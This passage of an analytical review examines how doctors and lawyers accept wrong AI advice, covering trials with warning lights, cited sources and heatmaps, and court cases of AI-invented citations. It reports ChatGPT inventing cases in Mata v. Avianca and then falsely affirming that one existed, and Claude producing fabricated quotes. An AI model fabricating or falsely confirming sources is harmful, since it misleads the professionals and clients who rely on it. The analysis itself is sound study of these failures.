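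The light is green only when all three models are completely confident, so even slight doubt turns it orange. Physicians who see orange on most recommendations, right and wrong, may come to treat it as normal. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is reasonable evidence that the warning helped, but the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. If the entire gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases were about 15 points higher.

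The average doesn't show whether the warning only helped physicians reject wrong advice or also led them to reject some right advice. If it did both, the average combines a larger gain on the altered cases with a loss on the unaltered ones. Qazi and colleagues plan to release anonymized participant data when the paper is published, which could let other researchers compare the two groups of cases.

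The physicians who saw the light also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The general figure could even reassure physicians, because one who reads that ChatGPT gets 90% of test questions right would expect fewer than one error in the six cases, when there were three. The light probably had the larger effect, since only it could help physicians tell one recommendation from another.

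The two trials used different models and different physicians, and the later one had no group with error-free advice, so it did not measure how much the errors lowered physicians' scores. The results therefore also don't show that the warning undid about half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial.

### When the rating models make the same mistake

Averaging several models' ratings helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each miss 20% of the errors in the recommendations, and a physician gets no useful warning only when all three miss the same error. If their misses are independent, the physician gets no useful warning for 0.8% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the models always miss the same errors, the rate is 20%. If all three share half of their misses and the rest are independent, the rate is about 10%, so using three models instead of one would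 only halve it.

Models from different companies may well make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same medical literature. If an outdated guideline appears widely in that literature, all three models might confidently approve a treatment that doctors no longer recommend. The physician would then see wrong advice with an orange or green light, which could be worse than seeing it with no light.

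One of the raters, GPT-5.1, also wrote the recommendations, so its ratings were not independent of the advice. In the invented example, if GPT-5.1 rates its own wrong recommendation at 95%, the other two models' ratings have to average less than 72.5% for the light to turn red.

Inserting the errors probably made this problem look smaller than it is. The researchers altered advice that GPT-5.1 had written, so the model had not made the mistakes itself. It could often have recognized them when it rated the altered advice, as could other models capable of diagnosing the same case. In ordinary use, the advice is wrong because the model has misjudged the case. The model is likely to misjudge the case again when it rates the advice, and the same features of the case may mislead other models.

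This may partly explain why the warning worked better than the uncertainty displays tested by Villavicencio and colleagues, which did not make people less likely to accept a model's own mistakes. The Pakistani physicians also knew far more about the subject than Villavicencio's participants, so a red light could prompt them to use that knowledge.

The trial's high error rate also made the warning light more reliable than it would be if errors were rarer. Suppose the light is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights indicate a real error. When only 5% are wrong, 30% do, and the rest are false alarms. Physicians who saw mostly false alarms might start to ignore the light. A single session with six cases couldn't show whether they would.

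Errors may have been easier or harder to catch in written cases than they would be in a clinic. The vignettes in the warning trial supplied the patient's history, examination findings and first laboratory results, so physicians didn't have to work out what to ask. They had about 12 minutes per case and no other patients waiting. But they couldn't examine the patient, order another test or see whether a treatment was working, all of which can expose a wrong diagnosis. They also couldn't question ChatGPT, because the researchers had prepared its recommendations in advance so that everyone saw the same text.

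Inserting errors gave the researchers enough wrong recommendations to study with a few dozen physicians. However, a fairer test of the traffic light would use the model's own mistakes, as Chanda and colleagues did in their study of dermatology questions.

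## Doctors shown an answer with its sources

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the mistakes came from CORA, an AI system the researchers built to answer dermatology questions and show the passages behind each answer. Displayed sources should protect doctors, who can check whether the passages support the answer. The FDA's fourth criterion is based on much the same idea. The study tested how doctors use the sources after reading them.

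### How CORA finds its sources

CORA uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model receives documents to read before it answers. It works in five steps:

1. A language model called Qwen3 plans the search. It chooses which collections to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The system retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question.
3. Qwen3 rates the passages as sufficient or insufficient. If they are insufficient, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
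4. A ranking program picks the ten most relevant passages.
5. A second language model chooses an answer, with instructions to use only those passages and to list the ones it used.

CORA searched 72 European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook to answer the physicians' questions. The answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

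The citations are therefore the model's own list of the passages it used. Qwen3 rates the passages before the answer is written, so its rating can't catch an answer that departs from them. No later step checks whether a cited passage establishes the answer.

The researchers kept only the questions for which Qwen3 found sufficient evidence, 2,207 out of 4,855. On those questions, retrieval raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points for Llama 4 and 0.3 for GPT-5. It helped more on case reports published after the models' training, where Llama 4 improved from 51.3% to 62.2%. The physicians answered exam questions, not case reports, so CORA would probably have given them nearly the same answers without search, which mainly gave them something to check the answers against.

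### Sixteen questions, each answered twice

The 46 physicians worked in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Their invitation described a study of a decision-support tool and did not mention that some of its answers were wrong. Each physician went through three steps for each of 16 multiple-choice questions:

1. The physician answered the question unaided.
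2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the first answer.

The researchers instructed physicians to judge each passage regardless of whether CORA's answer seemed correct, and repeated this above every rating. Physicians never learned whether an answer was right. To save them reading time, the researchers had Llama-4 Scout highlight the relevant sentences without access to the answer it had chosen. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the reputation of its source. They expected a session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

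### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The table covers all 736 decisions.

| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong at first** | 110 | 105 |

With CORA, physicians corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. If a new error matters as much as a corrected one, CORA was clearly worth having. It would stop being worthwhile only if the average new error did more than 4.8 times as much harm as the average correction prevented.

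The two reliance measures were almost equal. Physicians who were wrong at first switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right, and physicians who were right at first kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA's was wrong.

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
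| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 23 overturned answers followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had chosen the same right answer as the physician, who then changed to a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues do not explain these six changes. Some may be slips, or a cited passage may have led the physician to doubt the right answer.

Most of the 110 corrections were probably due to CORA rather than to physicians reconsidering on their own. As the last row shows, when CORA was also wrong, physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong first answers. If they often corrected themselves without help, they should have corrected some of these, even though the questions may have been harder and CORA's wrong answer may have distracted them from the right one.

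The false acceptance rate was between 18% and 66% across the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong. Both figures assume that the 17 physicians who gave up a right answer all switched to CORA's. The higher figure also assumes that all 44 decisions that were wrong throughout ended on CORA's wrong answer. When CORA was right, physicians ended up with its answer about 90% of the time.

The physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had accepted every answer CORA gave, five points more than they scored with its help. They made more errors by rejecting right answers (61 cases) than by switching to wrong ones (17).

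The balance can be less favourable outside an experiment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. Reviewing physicians found that the system had removed an existing risk from the notes in 118 encounters and made an actively harmful recommendation in 115. The final notes included 67 of those harmful recommendations, an acceptance rate of about 58%. The system therefore removed fewer than two risks for each harmful recommendation recorded. Some clinicians may have planned the same treatment anyway, and the notes don't show how many patients came to harm.

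### When a citation seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right at first, kept the answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

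Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

The share of physicians who switched to a right answer rose from 34% without apparent support to 77% with it, while the share who switched to a wrong answer rose from 8% to 65%. Apparent support therefore made physicians much more likely to switch and somewhat less selective about which answers they switched to.

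In 75 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, and the physician found no citation supportive. CORA was right in 50 of these, but the physicians' caution made them turn down 33 of those 50 answers. The paper's claim that physicians' judgments served them well when they found the evidence unsupportive is therefore only half true. Always following CORA in the 75 decisions would have corrected 33 more errors and introduced 23 more. The physicians' caution was the better policy only if a new error is at least 1.4 times as bad as a missed correction, which may well be so in medicine.

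Answers with apparent support were more likely to be right. The published percentages imply that physicians found at least one supportive citation for about 81% of CORA's right answers and for exactly half of its wrong ones (46 of 92). About 92% of answers with apparent support were right, compared with 73% of those without it. It is therefore reasonable for doctors to trust supported answers more, but they will also find apparent support for many wrong answers.

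### Passages that are on topic but don't settle the question

A passage can be about the right disease and even the right drug without containing the fact that makes an answer correct. One item in the study depended on the difference between two forms of rosacea, a skin condition of the face. One form mainly causes redness and visible blood vessels, while the other also causes bumps and pustules. A passage that lists facial redness as a sign of rosacea would be on topic whichever form CORA chose, but it could not show which form was correct, because redness occurs in both. A reader has to check whether the passage would fit a wrong answer equally well.

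The passage about Saint Anthony in the trivia experiment misled people in much the same way. Physicians know far more about skin disease than most people know about saints, but that knowledge can mislead them here, because a dermatologist may fill in the missing step from memory and believe it came from the passage.

Showing several passages also makes it more likely that one will seem to support the answer. The physicians saw up to five per question. If each passage cited for a wrong answer had an independent 20% chance of looking supportive, at least one of five would look supportive 67% of the time. In the study, physicians judged 60.6% of the individual passages supportive by majority vote, but found at least one supportive passage for 80.2% of the questions. Their agreement about individual passages was only low to moderate, which suggests that it is often unclear whether a text establishes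 an answer.

CORA could only cite passages from its database, so the text on the screen was real. By contrast, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of questions about intensive care for brain conditions, found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. A doctor can discover a fabricated reference by searching for it, but has to read carefully and know something about the subject to notice that a real passage doesn't adequately support the answer.

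*Verified Misguidance* (2026), summarising earlier audits, reports that as many as 90% of language models' medical responses lack full support from their sources. Readers don't seem to reward good citations much, either. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which AI responses users preferred and found that irrelevant citations raised a response's appeal almost as much as supporting ones. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with AI answers about difficult cases correlated only weakly with objective measures of citation quality.

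### Whether the citations caused the switching

The difference between 92.0% and 34.8% is large, and the confidence intervals (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%) don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the groups contain only 25 and 23 decisions. It is much harder to tell whether apparent support made physicians switch.

Physicians rated the passages after they saw CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, despite the instructions, and would have switched whatever the passages contained. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer may also have been more likely to see support in the passages and to change their answer. The researchers did not assign support at random, so the two groups of decisions also involved different questions. A wrong answer that is nearly right tends to have more convincing sources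 and to persuade more doctors even without them.

Faulty answer keys are another possible source of error. If a key is out of date and CORA gives the current answer, CORA's sources may support that answer even though it is marked wrong. Such cases would be concentrated in the group where physicians saw support for a "wrong" answer. If 2% of the keys were wrong in this way, about 15 of CORA's 92 apparent mistakes would have been right answers. The group contains only 23 decisions, so a few such cases could noticeably exaggerate the effect.

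Every physician saw citations, so the study has no comparison for the 64.6% average and can't show whether physicians would have rejected more of CORA's errors without citations. Citations might have reduced false acceptance overall, by giving physicians grounds to reject the unsupported errors.

The procedure also differed from ordinary practice in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. Doctors had to inspect and rate every passage, which few would do in a busy clinic, but a doctor who had marked a passage as supportive may have felt bound to follow it. Hiding the names of the guidelines removed a reason for trust that doctors would normally have. Answering before they saw the AI's answer probably helped doctors resist it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians and laypeople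 deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation.

The study is good evidence that doctors are more likely to follow a wrong answer when it appears to be supported, but weaker evidence that citations cause them to do so. The paper describes its estimates of harmful reliance as imprecise and observational.

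### Image explanations and a biased model

An earlier American trial assigned explanations at random, which allows a firmer conclusion about cause and effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

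About half of the participants saw only the predictions. The rest also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model, which could reveal the model's bias. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

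Participants were 73.0% accurate without AI. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with recovering all 11 points. The comparison with unaided work also shows that the biased advice made performance worse. The trial of altered advice in Pakistan could not establish whether the advice did harm or merely failed to help.

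A heatmap is a poor tool for checking a diagnosis. It shows which part of the image influenced the model but not why, so the clinician has to work out that a bright patch over the bones means the model is estimating the patient's age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A written passage is easier to understand than a heatmap, which may also make it more persuasive when it is irrelevant.

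Heatmaps seem to add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

### Trials that varied explanations or citations

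Written explanations have since had mixed effects on doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| GPT-4 output | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis, when its explanation was also wrong |
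|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points ahead of those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find GPT-4's errors. Their data doesn't support this, because radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with or without the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, which explains part of the advantage. The 80% for ranked lists is based on only seven cases in which GPT-4's first choice was wrong, and they were not all the same cases it got wrong in the other formats.

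In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 medical students received correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. The researchers controlled whether the explanations were correct, which Chanda's team did not do with citations.

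The trials that did vary citations measured doctors' opinions of the advice. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that cites the exact page of a guideline and previews the text. They rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT's. UroBot's recommendations were also better, so the urologists had more than one reason to prefer it.

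Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, broke cancer treatment recommendations into separate claims and linked each to a guideline. Among 356 clinicians, this raised the share expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Checking claims one by one could well reveal when a passage doesn't fully support a claim. But more trust is an improvement only when the recommendation is right, and CORA's physicians put more trust in right and wrong answers alike.

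Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that establish the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, and show some answers with no passage. They would probably have to insert the errors deliberately, as Qazi's team did. At CORA's natural error rate, 46 physicians produced only 23 decisions in which a physician first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer that appeared to be supported. Collecting 100 such decisions in the same way would take about 200 physicians.

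## Lawyers who filed invented court cases

In most of the experiments so far, participants knew researchers were studying them, and nobody's health or money depended on their answers beyond a small payment. Court filings are evidence from ordinary work, where a lawyer who makes a mistake can be fined, lose a client or lose the right to practice. Many lawyers have still cited AI-invented cases in their filings, and judges have described in detail how it happened.

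### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. They supported this argument with six cases that did not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, explained how this happened.

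Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, did the research. He worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT before and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

He first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy "tolled" (paused) the time limit. ChatGPT agreed that the bankruptcy did so, but cited no cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and it invented cases. In all the prompts Castel quotes from this stage, the lawyer was asking for support for the argument, without checking whether any such cases existed.

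ChatGPT supplied only summaries and excerpts of the invented cases. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and the names of real judges, but Judge Castel described its legal analysis as "gibberish". The case began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another invented case cited itself as precedent.

Schwartz searched for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, though it is unclear whether this was before or after the filing. He testified that he thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, checked its style but read none of the cases.

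Mata's lawyers filed their brief on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases it cited. Judge Castel couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca, one of Mata's lawyers, to produce copies. In April, Mata's lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. In May he told the court he had relied on this answer. In June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the changing explanations as evidence of bad faith.

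The answers he got could not verify the case, because they came from the system that had invented it. A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A law clerk had found fabricated quotes in a draft written with Anthropic's Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotes that were fabricated or misrepresented.

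Castel ordered Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as having written an invented case. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca's lawyers raised it.

The penalty was therefore largely for what the lawyers did after the original mistake. By late April, Schwartz had strong reasons to doubt the cases and, in Castel's view, deliberately avoided confirming that they were fake, so this was no longer a simple false acceptance. Other decisions also involve both false acceptance and further misconduct. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases, and it also found that she had made false statements to a judge about where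 they came from, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026).

### Checking whether a case exists

A citation to an American case gives the volume and page where the case is printed. ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, but that page belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Errors like this are unusually easy to identify, because no panel of experts is needed to decide whether a cited case exists.

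Failing to find a case in one database doesn't quite prove that it is fake, because no free collection is complete. But a court can check its own records to determine whether it decided a case. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not genuine.

Checking citations is also inexpensive. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that looks up one citation at a time. A version for developers checks all the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million. Anyone with access to a commercial legal database can also check citations there.

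Suppose that looking up a citation takes $5 worth of a lawyer's time and that filing an invented case costs $5,000. By the rule for checking medical answers, the lookup is worthwhile unless the citation is more than 99.9% likely to be real. Even if courts noticed only one invented case in ten, the threshold would still be 99%.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. If each citation independently has that chance of being fake, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one fake citation.

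Some citation errors are harder to catch than an invented case. Liu and colleagues inserted five types of error into excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them, with tools for searching legal databases and the web.

| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| The case is real but does not support the point | 84.0% |
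| The quotation does not match the case | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A lookup is enough for the first two types, but the others require the text of the decision. Deciding whether a real case supports a point also takes judgment, much as it did when doctors decided whether CORA's passages supported its answers.

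Even an easy check doesn't help if nobody does it. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that she had cited nonexistent cases and attributed fictitious paragraphs to real judgments. The court thought a "cursory" search of its own database would have exposed many of the errors. People also give the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, though it is just as easy to rule out.

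### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about material that AI systems invented. He began collecting the decisions in 2025, and the list had 2,334 cases when the *ABA Journal*, an American lawyers' magazine, interviewed him in November 2026. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

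Charlotin normally adds an entry only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, but makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve other invented content, such as false quotations.

Most of the people responsible were representing themselves. According to Hicks, more than 800 of the cases involved licensed lawyers, a little over a third of the total. In a smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The remaining 18% were mixed or unclear.

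Lawyers are probably better at catching invented cases, since they know how to look up a case and usually have a database to search. But the split doesn't prove this, as Lee points out, because it depends on how many people in each group use AI and how closely courts examine their filings.

Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. The Straits Times reported that 1,116 of the database's 1,600 entries in June 2026 came from the United States and 59 from Britain. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the United States.

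### The missing denominator

To calculate a false acceptance rate, researchers would need to know how many invented cases people saw in AI drafts, including those they caught and deleted before filing. Nobody has that number. A case reaches the database only after several other things have happened:

Entries = drafts with an invented case × share the filer fails to catch × share that a court notices, writes about and Charlotin finds

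Only the middle term resembles a false acceptance rate, and very different values can produce the same count. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Careless filers | Careful filers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented case | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share the filer fails to catch | 80% | 2% |
| Drafts filed with an invented case | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 40% |
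| Entries | 800 | 800 |

Court decisions rarely record fabrications that were caught before filing, because a properly corrected draft gives the court no fabrication to rule on. The Louisiana case is an exception because the law clerk caught some of the fabricated quotes before filing, but the lawyer then filed others.

Dividing the count by the number of lawsuits doesn't solve the problem. The legal software company Clio did this in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* and got about one documented incident per 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. Documented incidents are rare, then, but many of those lawsuits may have involved no AI research, and the figure leaves out every invented case that no court noticed.

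An audit of a defined set of court filings would show how often they contain invented cases, including ones that judges and opponents had missed. A Columbia University study of scientific papers found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in the medical database PubMed in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. But an audit of filings wouldn't count the invented cases that lawyers had removed before filing. Measuring how often lawyers accept invented cases would take an experiment in which they review drafts containing them.

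The count's growth from 1,455 in mid-May 2026 to 2,334 in November is also hard to interpret. More people were probably using AI for legal work, but judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for fake citations, and publicity may have brought Charlotin more referrals.

The number of new cases per quarter has recently fallen. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models. That is plausible, although Liu and colleagues found that free ChatGPT models had stopped improving on legal citations by GPT-5.1. People may also be checking citations more, or judges may be writing about the problem less.

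Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding decisions to the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision and the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 1,630 of the decisions now in the database date from before May 17. The database had only 1,455 entries that day, so Charlotin must have added about 175 of them later. The figures for recent quarters will probably also rise as he adds more decisions, though perhaps not enough to reverse the trend.

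### Who catches the error

In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Avianca's lawyers discovered the problem within two weeks, before the court had ruled on the motion, and the judge provided a second check. Most medical decisions have no opponent looking for errors in the doctor's reasoning, so a patient may learn that an answer was wrong only by getting worse. Unlike many court mistakes, some of that harm can't be reversed.

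False citations cost money even when someone catches them. One New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Clients can lose far more when their lawyer fails to check, just as patients can suffer when a doctor fails to. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a federal court entered judgment against a party because its lawyer kept filing false citations despite repeated warnings, according to The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*.

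Judges can also accept wrong answers. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a trial judge issued a temporary order against Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. According to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of the legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in the case in October 2026.

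The trial court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool but called the errors "clerical". The Fifth Circuit disagreed. It canceled the later preliminary injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case, because an observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial. The invented material was not its only reason, as it also accused the trial court of manipulating the law. The ruling matters because the side that had won the injunction lost it, and because the errors came from the court itself, whose checking is supposed to protect both sides.

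The safeguards in law also make these errors possible to count, because an opponent objects, and a judge investigates and names the invented case in a written decision. When a doctor accepts a wrong answer from an AI system, the result may look like an ordinary complication or a disease that didn't respond to treatment, and nobody may connect it to the system. A short list of known medical incidents would therefore be weak evidence that such errors are rare.
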